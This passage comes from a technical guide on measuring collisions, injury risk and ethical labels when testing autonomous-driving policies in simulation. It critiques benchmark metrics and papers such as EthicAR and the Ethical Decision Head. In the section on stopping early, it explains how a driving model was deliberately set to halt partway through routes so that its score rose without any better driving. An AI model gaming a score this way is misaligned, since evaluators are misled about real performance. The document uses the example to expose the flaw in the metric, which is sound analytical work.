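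Time to collision also misses some close calls. A car that overtakes a cyclist at 50 km/h with 20 centimetres to spare has an infinite time to collision throughout, because their paths are parallel. Time to collision is also infinite for a car that arrives a tenth of a second after a running child has cleared its path. The near-miss question therefore also includes a 0.5-metre gap threshold, which catches both cases. The opposite error happens on bends, where two cars following their own lanes can appear to be heading straight for each other.

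### Fault, and the car behind

Many benchmarks count a collision only if the ego vehicle was at fault. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the ego vehicle is at fault in nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city traffic, if it hits a stopped road user, one in front of it, or one in the next lane while changing lanes. Collisions don't count if another road user hits the ego vehicle from behind or if the ego vehicle is standing still. NAVSIM, a later benchmark that draws on the same data, uses similar rules. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists three at-fault cases: contact with anything stationary, contact at the ego vehicle's front, and contact at its side while it is in an intersection or across several lanes. A single at-fault collision with a static object such as a traffic cone scores 0.5, and one with a person or vehicle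 scores 0. A collision that wasn't the ego vehicle's fault scores 1, the same as no collision.

These exemptions make sense because other road users in NAVSIM replay their recorded movements and cannot react, so if the policy brakes where the recorded driver did not, the vehicle behind may hit it. But in a hazard test, the same rules give full marks to a car moving along a single lane away from an intersection even if a child runs into its side. Theodoridis and colleagues changed the rules so that side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts whenever the car is moving.

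Being hit from behind after an emergency stop is harder to classify. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and a second car is following 12 metres behind at the same speed. A child appears 25 metres ahead. The second driver reacts one second after the first car brakes, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops well short of the child, but the second car hits it at about 30 km/h. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s², it stops just short of the child and the second car stops in time. The harder braking caused an avoidable crash, yet a policy that brakes this way gets the same collision score as the gentler one under nuPlan and NAVSIM, because both exempt the car from blame for being hit from behind. *NAVSIM* (2024) acknowledges that this exemption gives little importance to the scene behind the car.

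Now move the child to 15 metres. The car needs almost the full 8 m/s² to stop, and the rear-end hit is the price of sparing the child. The contact looks identical in the log, so it helps to record the braking that the hazard required next to the braking that the car used:

$$a_{\text{needed}}=\frac{v^2}{2(d-vt)}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ the distance to the child and $t$ the delay. The result is 4.3 m/s² at 25 metres and 7.9 m/s² at 15 metres.

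The following driver's behaviour matters just as much. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) treats overlapping positions in a simulation as only a potential collision, because the driver behind might have reacted. Determining whether a collision would have happened requires a model of that driver. Fault rules also differ between benchmarks. If the car swerves into the next lane to avoid the child and a vehicle there hits it from behind, the car is at fault under the rules of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which make an exception for lane changes, but not under those of Theodoridis and colleagues.

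An ethical test should count every contact first, then use a named rule to record fault in a separate field. It should report both the overall contact rate and the at-fault rate, because readers can't work out the overall rate from the at-fault rate alone.

### How software miscounts collisions

CARLA's collision sensor produces one event per collision per frame. At 20 frames a second, a car that scrapes along a van for half a second generates ten events. Foretellix, a maker of driving-test software, documents a checker that counts each crash twice because it creates a record for each of the two objects involved. A simple remedy is to merge all the car's contacts with the same road user unless the two have been apart for at least a second.

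Software can also leave collisions out of the record. The collision function in Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module* stops at the first collision it finds. *LLM-Assist* (2024) says that nuPlan's official metrics exclude road users involved in a collision from the assessment in later frames. This prevents double counting, but it also omits a second impact with the same person.

Ending an episode at first contact causes the most serious loss of information. A car that clips the child and swerves into a cyclist a second later gets the same record as one that clips the child and stops. Episodes should continue until everyone involved has come to rest, or for a fixed time such as ten seconds.

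Collisions can happen between time steps. Many driving models output a position every half second, and at 50 km/h a car covers 6.9 metres in that time, more than the length of most cars. A program that checks only those positions could miss a pedestrian the car hit between them. Theodoridis and colleagues check 100 times a second, which reduces the distance between checks to 14 centimetres. Collision detectors can also have bugs, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) presents a method for finding such bugs in driving simulators. Staging a few collisions with known results before the test, including a glancing one, is a quick way to check the whole process of recording and classification.

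### Ethical labels

Some claims go beyond physical outcomes, as when Vakili and colleagues treat their car's side impacts at the failed signal as the lesser harm. Such labels need written rules, because otherwise they reflect little more than the impression of whoever watched the replay.

A rule for "protected the pedestrian" might require the car to either miss the pedestrian or hit them at least 15 km/h slower than in a run where it did not respond, and to hit no other vulnerable road user. A program can apply this rule using the log.

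The label "chose the lesser harm" has much stricter requirements. The car must have had another action available that would have led to greater harm on a measure fixed in advance. There should also be evidence that the presence of the person it spared affected its action. Researchers can test this by removing the cyclist and rerunning the same variation. If the car still hits the van, it was not steering to spare the cyclist, and the outcome was less harmful only by luck.

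Where a label still needs judgment, two people should code every episode independently, without knowing which policy drove. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders label 40 episodes as "protected" or "not protected" and agree on 34, so $p_o$ is 0.85. If each uses "protected" for half the episodes, $p_e$ is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$, and kappa is $(0.85-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.7$. That is decent agreement, though with only 40 episodes kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

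The same 34 agreements mean much less if each coder calls 36 of the 40 episodes "protected". Chance agreement then rises to $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, and kappa falls to 0.17. The coders agree mostly because they give nearly every episode the same label, and they rarely agree on the exceptions. Researchers should publish kappa with the full two-by-two table of labels, using the labels assigned before the coders discussed their disagreements. Two people can apply a bad rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't show that the rule is good.

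Agreement between coders can't be calculated when there is only one. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked the annotations on 152 images of roadworks and found no problem in 94.1% of them. They describe this as a single-rater screening in which an AI model inspected the images. The check is useful for finding gross errors, but it doesn't show how often a second rater would have disagreed.

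### Episodes that fail

Sahu and colleagues are more instructive on missing results. They compared four driving systems in CARLA on 76 roadworks scenarios, each in three kinds of weather, which makes 228 scheduled routes per system. When they froze the results for their main comparison, 211 routes had valid results for all four. They later reran the failures and published the complete set as well, so the effect of the missing 17 is visible:

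| System | Success rate, 211 routes | Success rate, 228 routes | Collisions, 211 routes | Collisions, 228 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 34.3% | 33.3% | 47 | 47 |
| BF++ with camera | 31.3% | 30.3% | 45 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 37.4% | 38.2% | 71 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 1.5% | 1.3% | about 244 | 261 |

The order of the success rates stayed the same, but SimLingo's lead over the better version of BF++, Sahu and colleagues' system, grew from 3.1 to 4.8 points. The 17 missing routes were all in one simulated town, so they were not a random sample, and SimLingo succeeded on about eight of them, a better rate than on the rest. The collision columns also count individual collisions rather than episodes with a collision. TransFuser++ had 261 collisions on 228 routes, so dividing collisions by routes would give a "collision rate" above 100%.

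Their rule for failures is good because it excluded no route for how a system drove. If a system got stuck, left the route or crashed into something, they counted the result. If the simulator or test software failed, they reran the route with the same settings and seed.

Exclusions that depend on the outcome are far more dangerous. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* leaves out runs with collisions it classes as unavoidable. A collision counts as unavoidable unless the camera and lidar both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or about 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. If a child stepped out from behind a van one second before impact, the sensors could not meet that threshold, so the rule would exclude the very collisions that a child scenario is meant to study. The rule also removes only collisions, so runs in which the car happened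 to avoid an equally sudden hazard stay in the count. If 20 of 100 runs end in a collision and the rule removes ten of them, the collision rate falls from 20% to 11% (10 of 90).

One model tested by Theodoridis and colleagues sometimes failed to produce a usable path, and they excluded those samples, which made up at most 0.15% of any group. That is harmless among 3,228 samples, but in a test of 40 episodes, a single exclusion removes 2.5% of the data. A car that receives no usable command can also still hit a child. An episode with invalid output should therefore continue with whatever the vehicle would do by default, and the result should count against the policy.

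A workable rule, written down before the first run, is to rerun an episode up to twice with the same variation and seed if the simulator fails. An episode that still fails stays in the scheduled total as missing. A contact logged before the failure still counts, because a violent impact may itself crash the simulator. The report then gives the collision rate twice, counting the missing episodes first as safe and then as collisions. If 36 of 40 scheduled episodes are valid and 6 of those end in a collision, the rate among valid episodes is 17%, but the rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. If a policy's advantage disappears within that range, the researchers need to fix the simulator before claiming the advantage.

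## Measuring collisions, harm and who bears it

Researchers have to choose what to divide the number of collisions by. Suppose two policies each drive 100 episodes of 300 metres, in which a script releases a child at a fixed moment. Policy A drives hesitantly. In 40 episodes it arrives after the child has crossed, and in some others it stops and never restarts, so it covers only 20 km. It has 12 collisions, and in five of them the car behind hit it after it braked hard. Policy B meets the child in 90 episodes, covers the full 30 km and has 15 collisions, one of them from behind. No episode has more than one collision, and every collision is in an episode where the car met the child.

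| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per episode | 12% | 15% | A |
| Collisions per hazard met | 20% | 17% | B |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| At-fault collisions per episode | 7% | 14% | A |

The rate per episode favors A for arriving late, which may be an accident of the script's timing. The rate per hazard met removes that advantage, but it would also ignore the benefit of deliberately slowing down beside parked vehicles and so avoiding an emergency. A better script would release the child when the car is a set distance away. Every car would then meet the hazard, so the two rates would agree, and a car that approaches slowly would still benefit because it needs less room to stop.

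Collisions per kilometre is a sensible measure of ordinary driving, but in a hazard test the designer chooses the distance. If each episode began with an extra kilometre of empty road, A's rate would fall to 0.10 and B's to 0.12, and A would rank as safer although neither policy would drive differently near the child. As described earlier, the at-fault rate leaves out five crashes that A's own braking may have caused.

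### The driving score

Many CARLA benchmarks combine progress and collisions in one number, the driving score. For $n$ routes, Wang and colleagues give it as

$$DS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i\prod_j p_j^{(i)}$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each $p_j$ is a penalty for one infraction. The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits a pedestrian and once drives too slowly scores 90 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 31.5. If it had hit a vehicle instead of the pedestrian, it would have scored 37.8.

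These penalties weight some infractions oddly. Driving too slowly twice multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same whether the impact is at 5 km/h or 50 km/h.

Comparing scores from different protocols can also change a ranking. Hydra-NeXt, the model from the last section, scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under a more lenient one. SafeDrive scored 66.77 under the more lenient protocol, about 7 points below Hydra-NeXt, but it would appear slightly ahead if that score were compared with Hydra-NeXt's 65.89.

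SafeDrive had the best results of eight models on three open-loop safety measures, including at-fault collisions, but ranked only fifth on driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. The slow-driving explanation doesn't fit their data, because the scores they compare come from the protocol that excludes slow driving from the driving score. Across the eight models, driving score correlated more closely with open-loop progress (a rank correlation of 0.83) than with avoidance of at-fault collisions (0.45). Eight models is a small sample, and their collision results were all between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with driving score. Still, it would be unwise to use driving score to measure how well a policy protects people.

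### How stopping early raises the score

On long routes the formula has a worse flaw, which Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out and then used to raise their own model's score. Penalties multiply with every infraction, whereas route completion only adds up. Let $I$ be the factor by which infractions reduce the score in each kilometre, $L$ the length of the route in kilometres and $x$ the fraction that the car completes. The expected score is roughly

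$$DS(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

which is highest at

$$x^*=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

For their own model, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated $L=10.3$ and $I=0.43$. That gives $x^*=0.115$, so the car should stop after about 1.2 km. They set it to stop after 1.5 km to allow for error in the estimates. Average route completion fell from 69% to 11%. The driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, although the model had not changed, because the car had less opportunity to hit things on the shorter drives.

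Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by the penalty per kilometre, $100\,x\,I$, instead of by the penalties accumulated so far, so that the score keeps rising until the end of the route. They recommended this for future challenges, but the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues still uses the old formula as its main Bench2Drive metric. The flaw is much less serious there because Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long. If infractions occur evenly along a route, stopping early raises the score only when the penalties for the whole route would multiply it by less than $1/e$, or 0.37.

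In a hazard scenario, though, the danger is in one place. Suppose the child appears 60% of the way along the route. A car that parks just before that point scores 60 if nothing penalises the stop. A car that drives on and hits the child with probability $q$ scores $100(1-0.5q)$ on average, so a policy that would hit the child more than 80% of the time scores higher by parking. Parking may even be the right choice for such a poor driver, but it doesn't count as handling the hazard.

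### Measuring caution

Any measure of collisions needs a measure of caution beside it, because a car that never moves never runs into anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that driving always involves accepting some residual risk, and that a planner that accepts none will freeze.

A small test can record the share of episodes in which the car gets past the hazard in time, and how much longer it takes than a reference driver. Variations with no hazard show how often it brakes hard unnecessarily. These results belong beside the collision rate because they show whether a policy with fewer collisions is simply better or trades speed for safety.

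In that trade, the delay per collision prevented depends on how rare the hazard is. In the earlier example, a car with a 0.2-second delay hits the child in 24% of variations at 50 km/h and in none at 30 km/h, but at 30 km/h it takes 4.8 seconds longer to pass 100 metres of parked cars. Over 100 test episodes, the slower speed adds 480 seconds and prevents 24 collisions, which is 20 seconds per collision. On a real street, the car loses those 4.8 seconds whether or not a child appears. If a child runs out once in every 10,000 passes, the delay is about 56 hours per collision prevented. Many people would still accept that delay, but they should see the 56-hour figure, which can't be calculated from a hazard test alone.

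### From collisions to injuries

So far a gentle bump has counted the same as a collision at full speed. Logging impact speed is an easy first correction, but the change in each party's velocity, given by the mass formula in the first section, is usually a better guide to injury. Suppose a 2,500 kg car travelling at 30 km/h and a 1,000 kg car travelling at 40 km/h collide at right angles. Their relative speed is $\sqrt{30^2+40^2}=50$ km/h. The heavy car's velocity changes by 14 km/h and the light car's by 36 km/h. For a pedestrian hit by a car, the change is nearly equal to the impact speed.

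An injury curve turns this into a probability. Geisslinger and colleagues use the logistic form

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, $c_0$ sets how low the risk starts, $c_1$ sets how quickly it rises, and $c_{\text{area}}$ adjusts for the part of the vehicle involved. They fitted one version for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, using crash records from the US road-safety agency. The outcome is an injury of at least grade 3 on a six-grade medical scale, which means a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong disability, and they leave out age and sex.

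For example, one policy might hit four pedestrians at 10 km/h and another might hit two at 50 km/h. With no adjustment for area, the illustrative values $c_0=5$ and $c_1=0.1$ per km/h, which are round numbers and not fitted, give a risk of serious injury of 1.8% at 10 km/h and 50% at 50 km/h. The expected number of serious injuries is then 0.07 for the first policy and 1.0 for the second, so the second does about 14 times as much harm with half as many collisions.

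A flatter curve, with $c_0=2.5$ and $c_1=0.05$, keeps the risk at 50% for the faster impact but raises it to 12% for the slower one. The expected injuries become 0.48 and 1.0, so the order stays the same but the gap is much smaller. The choice of curve can reverse other comparisons. Ten collisions at 10 km/h cause fewer expected injuries than one at 50 km/h on the steep curve (0.18 against 0.5) but more on the flat one (1.2 against 0.5). Researchers should therefore publish the impact speed of every collision, so that readers can try a different curve.

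Average impact speed is a misleading measure of harm. If a policy hits four people at 10 km/h and one at 50 km/h, the average is 18 km/h. If a later version avoids the four slow collisions but still has the fast one, the average rises to 50 km/h, even though the later version does less harm. Dividing the total expected harm by the number of episodes, counting episodes without a collision as zero harm, avoids this problem.

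### Who bears the risk

Two policies can do the same total harm to different people. Geisslinger and colleagues report results for the automated car, for all other road users, and for the vulnerable road users among them. The last two groups overlap, so adding all three results would count every pedestrian twice.

They also turn three moral principles into formulas. The total principle minimises average risk across the people involved, where risk is again the probability of a collision times its harm:

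$$J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

The equality principle minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The worst-off principle minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is:

$$J_M=\left[\max_i H_i\right]^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1$$

Harm lies between 0 and 1, so a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the term, which partly makes up for ignoring probability.

The three can disagree about a single manoeuvre. In this invented case a cyclist swerves in front of the car while another car approaches in the oncoming lane:

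| Option | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | **0.037** | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| Steer towards the oncoming lane | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.043 | **0.027** | 0.60 |
| Steer into a parked van | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 | **0.15** |

The total principle favours braking, the equality principle favours the oncoming lane, and the worst-off principle favours the van, where a collision is very likely but would be mild. The equality principle has a problem when used alone, because a car could satisfy it by endangering the safest person until everyone was equally at risk. This is partly why Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles in a weighted sum.

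The full method of Geisslinger and colleagues has a fourth principle, responsibility, which gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. This matters for the child behind the parked car, whose risk might count for less than that of an adult on the pavement if the child runs into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone who is running for their life, and that software can't be expected to know everything relevant. They left the principle out of their experiment because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

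Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to the principles, the selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard planner ignored risk. Most risk values were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Under the ethical planner, the car faced about as much risk as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially vulnerable ones, faced much less.

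The collisions that happened in the simulations support the ethical planner's advantage less strongly than the risk estimates do. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm to other road users from those collisions, the ethical and selfish planners came out about the same. The researchers point to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions, either of which could explain the result. A risk estimate shouldn't be the only result reported, because here it would have made the ethical planner's advantage look clear.

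### EthicAR

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, brought these principles into reinforcement learning. Their policy, EthicAR, picks a speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional control software then plans and follows a smooth path. Vakili and colleagues had to tune a weight for injuries against everything else. Li and Okhrin instead keep risk out of the reward and set a limit on it:

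$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $D$ is its expected total risk cost, and $\eta$ is the limit on $D$. The training program raises the penalty $\lambda$ while $D$ is above $\eta$ and lowers it afterward. High-risk moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the program replays them more often than others.

Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 scenarios from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tested it on 75 others that it had not seen. In ethical mode the cost combines the total, equality and worst-off principles. In selfish mode it includes only the car's own risk. The standard mode is a related algorithm with no risk cost at all. With the limit at 0.6, the average estimated risks were:

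| Mode | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The selfish mode achieves about 91% of the fall from 0.398 to 0.071. Most of the benefit to other people therefore comes from paying attention to risk at all, since a car that avoids crashes for its own sake also avoids crashing into others. Concern for others adds the remaining drop, from 0.099 to 0.071. Li and Okhrin report a spread of about 0.07 around each of those two averages, more than twice the size of that drop.

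Ethical mode also had the lower risk to others at the two looser limits, by 0.088 to 0.157 and by 0.099 to 0.119, which is some further evidence for that step. However, Li and Okhrin also trained two reduced versions of EthicAR, one without the extra replay of risky moments and one without memory of past time steps. In five of six comparisons, the ethical mode of these versions put others at more risk than the selfish mode did. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that the reduced versions had limited ability to learn ethical behaviour, but luck in training could produce the same pattern.

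The cost limit also makes the two modes hard to compare. The ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has one, so a limit of 0.6 may be considerably stricter in ethical mode, depending on the weights. A stricter limit would make the car more careful in general, which could explain why, at two of the three limits, the ethical mode had less risk to the car itself than the mode designed to protect it. Li and Okhrin found this result surprising and attribute it to cooperative driving, which is also possible. A fairer comparison would adjust the limits until both modes made equal progress and then compare who was at risk.

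### Scoring a policy with its own formula

The risk in that table comes from the same formula that shaped EthicAR's training. Any error in the formula therefore affects the training and the test alike. Three details of the formula suggest how this might happen:

- The risk is zero unless the car's planned outline overlaps the other road user's expected position. A car that plans to pass a cyclist with 10 cm to spare gets the same zero as one that leaves 2 metres.
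- The formula takes the highest risk within the planned time, which the policy itself chooses, up to 2 seconds. A collision 1.5 seconds ahead doesn't register in a plan that lasts 1 second.
- The "collision probability" works out at $e^{-D^2/2}$ when the outlines overlap, where $D$ is the distance from the other person's expected position, measured relative to the uncertainty of the prediction. If the car heads exactly for that position, the value is 1 even when the prediction is so vague that the person could be anywhere nearby. A risk of 0.071 is therefore a score and can't be read as a 7% chance of serious injury.

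There's no evidence that EthicAR exploited any of these, but the risk table could not reveal it if it had. Independent measures taken from the car's actual path could reveal it: the number of collisions, their impact speeds, and the smallest gap to each pedestrian or cyclist. A second injury curve, fitted to different crash data, would help check the severity estimates.

Li and Okhrin partly did this. They counted moments when the time to collision with another vehicle was under 2 seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25, and found only three isolated cases in ethical mode. The training cost included risk to others but not time to collision. They also describe a drive behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, where EthicAR stayed behind while the three other policies tried to overtake. Staying behind seems the right choice there, but a measure of delay would be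 useful for this kind of behaviour.

The figures so far come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The newest version, from November and retitled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), reports in its abstract 25–45% fewer conflicts across two benchmarks and five random seeds, with comfort within 5%. In traffic research, a conflict is usually an encounter that would end in a collision if nobody changed course. The drop in conflicts is a better headline result than the risk scores because conflicts are closer to something an outsider could count. The comparison is also at matched task success, which guards against a policy that looks safe because it gets less done.

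### One score or a table

*REBAR* (Diller et al., 2026) goes further and proposes a benchmark that reduces the ethical performance of autonomous systems to one "objective and repeatable" score. Repeatability is a reasonable aim, but the claim of objectivity is harder to accept because any single score has to fix how much one person's injury counts against another's, or against a late arrival. The driving score, for example, penalizes a pedestrian collision slightly less than two cases of slow driving. Probably nobody would defend that weighting as a moral view, and it is easy to miss because the score multiplies the penalties together.

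The usual alternative is a table with a separate row for each group and no weights, which can be defended as imposing nobody's values. Readers who have to choose a policy will still weigh the rows, often without noticing, and an author can influence them by discussing only the favourable ones. A table also doesn't settle which policy is better overall when one is better for pedestrians and the other for passengers, which is when people want help.

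Evaluators can show how the ranking of two policies depends on the weight given to each group's injuries without choosing the weights themselves. Suppose that in 100 episodes policy A causes an expected 0.5 serious injuries to its occupants and 2.0 to vulnerable road users, while policy B causes 2.0 and 1.0. If an injury to a vulnerable road user counts $w$ times as much as one to an occupant, the totals are $0.5+2w$ for A and $2+w$ for B, which are equal at $w=1.5$. The report can then print the table of injuries and state that B is better for anyone who gives vulnerable road users more than 1.5 times the weight of occupants, and A is better for anyone who gives them less. With more than two groups, the report can list which plausible combinations of weights change the ranking.

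## Choosing baselines and running them fairly

A learned policy that hits the child in 58% of variations may be doing badly or very well, depending on what other drivers would have done in the same situations. In the table below, as in earlier sections, the car travels at 50 km/h, the child appears 12 to 24 metres ahead, and all braking is at 8 m/s². The learned policy starts to brake after 0.5 seconds.

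| Driver | What the comparison tests | Collision rate | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Whether the hazard needs a response | 100% | 50 km/h |
| Reference driver, 1 s delay | Whether a competent human would do better | 100% | 39 km/h |
| Learned policy, 0.5 s delay | | 58% | 25 km/h |
| Full braking in lane, 0.2 s delay | Whether the policy adds anything to prompt braking | 24% | 16 km/h |

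The policy is much safer than the reference driver but much worse than a program that only brakes. Reporting only one of these baselines would mislead readers.

The first row is a check on the scenario itself. If a car that never responds hits the child in only 40% of variations, the other 60% contain no real hazard, and every policy that keeps driving gets credit for them.

Full braking in lane involves no ethical judgment, but it avoids every child who appears more than 14.8 metres ahead, so steering could lower its collision rate by at most 24 percentage points. A policy that collides more often than this baseline loses more through late or weak braking than it gains from anything else it has learned.

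### The Ethical Decision Head

Always taking the same action is also a useful baseline when a test marks decisions as right or wrong. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They used 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each possible path. The program makes one choice per scenario, with no simulated drive afterwards.

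A codebook of written rules gives the right answer under each of two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is keeping course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer, as the codebook defines it, is always to keep course.

Two raters from a college population, neither with any formal exposure to these theories, looked at pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives outcomes A and B the scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

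$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The training reward gave these scores a weight of 0.7 and fixed safety rules a weight of 0.3. For comparison, Mbrice and colleagues trained the program without the raters, on a reward computed directly from the scenario. They call this direct supervision.

With human feedback, the program matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Direct supervision peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, and that the program faithfully learned this preference. They relate it to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by failing to act. In their view, the program learned ethics as people practise it, which differs from philosophers' definitions.

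A program that always swerved left would be right in 100 of the 200 scenarios, or 50%. Its score on the 40 test scenarios depends on how the labels were split, but with a random split it would get about 20 right, and usually between 14 and 26. So the trained program probably did worse than this one, which ignores the scenario.

The trained program never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, which limited it to about 20 correct answers out of 40. It got 17, so it seems to have been good at telling when to keep course and when to swerve right. Neither omission bias nor self-sacrifice explains this pattern of errors well. Raters who disliked intervention should have discouraged swerves in both directions. The labels count only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would have been marked correct.

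A technical fault could also produce this pattern, for instance if the program stopped trying left swerves early in training. Mbrice and colleagues describe one of their graphs as evidence that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. One could check by counting how often the raters preferred a left swerve when it was the utilitarian answer, or by mirroring every scenario, swapping left and right, and training again. If the retrained program still never swerved left, the cause would almost certainly be technical.

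Mbrice and colleagues use the Kantian version to check the training software, and say it is not evidence of Kantian reasoning. They also take its success to rule out a technical fault. But a program that only ever chose one or two actions could easily pass this check, because the right answer never changes.

The 90.3% may not be comparable with the 42.5%. It is the highest point of a training curve, where the program was still choosing partly at random, so luck could have set the peak. A program can't score between 90.0% and 92.5% on 40 test scenarios, and no whole number out of 160 or 200 gives 90.3% either. The training curve with human feedback levelled off near 50%, so direct supervision very likely did learn the labels better, but how much better it would do on new scenarios is unknown.

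Even if the moral reading is right, it describes only two people, as Mbrice and colleagues say. They also concede that they kept no statistics on how well the graders who developed the codebook agreed.

### A rule-based planner

PDM-Lite is a planner with hand-written rules for CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a public driving challenge with 38 types of scenario. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that it solves all 38. It draws a path along the route, shifting it sideways where a scenario requires leaving the lane. It then predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds if they continue as they are, and chooses a target speed based on what is ahead. Finally, it simulates its own motion at that speed and sets the target speed to zero if the simulated car would overlap another vehicle.

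Zimmerlin and colleagues compared the planner PDM-Lite with several versions of a learned model on 400 short routes, each containing one scenario. The learned versions had average driving scores between 82 and 87, while PDM-Lite scored 99. PDM-Lite's score shows that nearly all the remaining failures are avoidable, at least for a driver with its information. Without that comparison, 87 might look close to the best possible score, and readers would focus mostly on small differences between the learned models.

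That last condition matters because PDM-Lite reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator, whereas the learned model uses a camera and lidar. By default, PDM-Lite slows down as soon as it predicts that a pedestrian will enter its path. A parked vehicle usually still hides the pedestrian from the camera at that point, so the braking depends on information the learned model does not have. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed PDM-Lite's settings so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from a pedestrian in plain view. Its own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change, but models trained to imitate it hit pedestrians about a quarter as often as before.

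PDM-Lite would be a reasonably fair baseline for the policy by Vakili and colleagues, since both get the positions of nearby objects from the simulator. It needs no training and makes no special provision for vulnerable people beyond avoiding collisions. If it protected the cyclist and the child as well as the learned policy did, any benefit of the ethical reward would have to appear elsewhere, for instance in the variations where a collision is unavoidable. A planner like this is also an easy way to find broken scenarios, since a variation that it fails is worth replaying before blaming the learned policy.

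Other rule-based planners are much weaker than PDM-Lite. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) used the Intelligent Driver Model with a fixed rule for staying in lane. The model sets acceleration from the car's speed and from the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. PDM-Lite uses the same formula, but only to propose a speed, which it can then reject based on its forecast. A formula for following traffic is a weak baseline when the danger comes from the side, so "better than a rule-based planner" means little unless the report names the planner.

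### The same learner without the ethical term

Researchers can find out what the ethical part of a reward contributes by training the same program again without that part and keeping everything else the same. The selfish and standard modes of EthicAR, described in the last section, are baselines of roughly this kind.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) compares an agent trained on the task reward alone with one whose reward has a second term based on human behaviour. Under this term, the agent loses reward for actions that it favours but people almost never take, and gains reward for actions that people strongly prefer but it has so far been less likely to choose. In one driving task, the basic objective penalises hitting cars but not hitting the injured cats lying in some lanes, so a driver trained on that objective has no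 reason to avoid the cats. Wu and Lin generated the "human" data by computer, from random movement that follows ethical rules. If the second term leads the car around the cats, this shows that the method can pass a rule from data to driver, but not that it could find such a rule in real human driving.

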